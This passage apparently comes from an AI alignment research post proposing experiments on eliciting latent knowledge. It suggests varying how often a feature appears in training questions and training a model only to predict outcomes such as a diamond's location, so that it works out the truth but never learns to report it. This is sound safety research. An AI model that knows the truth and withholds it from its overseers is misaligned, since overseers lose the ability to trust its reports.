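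The experimenters should also vary how prominent each feature is, for example by asking about Carol in 10, 50 or 90 percent of the training questions. Canavan and colleagues' results suggest that this could decide the outcome. The hardest version would train the model only to predict measurements and later events that depend on where the diamond is, such as whether a jeweller who opens the vault next week pays for it. It would never ask the model "Is it true?" about a vault. Working out the truth would then help the model predict, but the model would never have learned to report it, like the predictor in the original ELK story.
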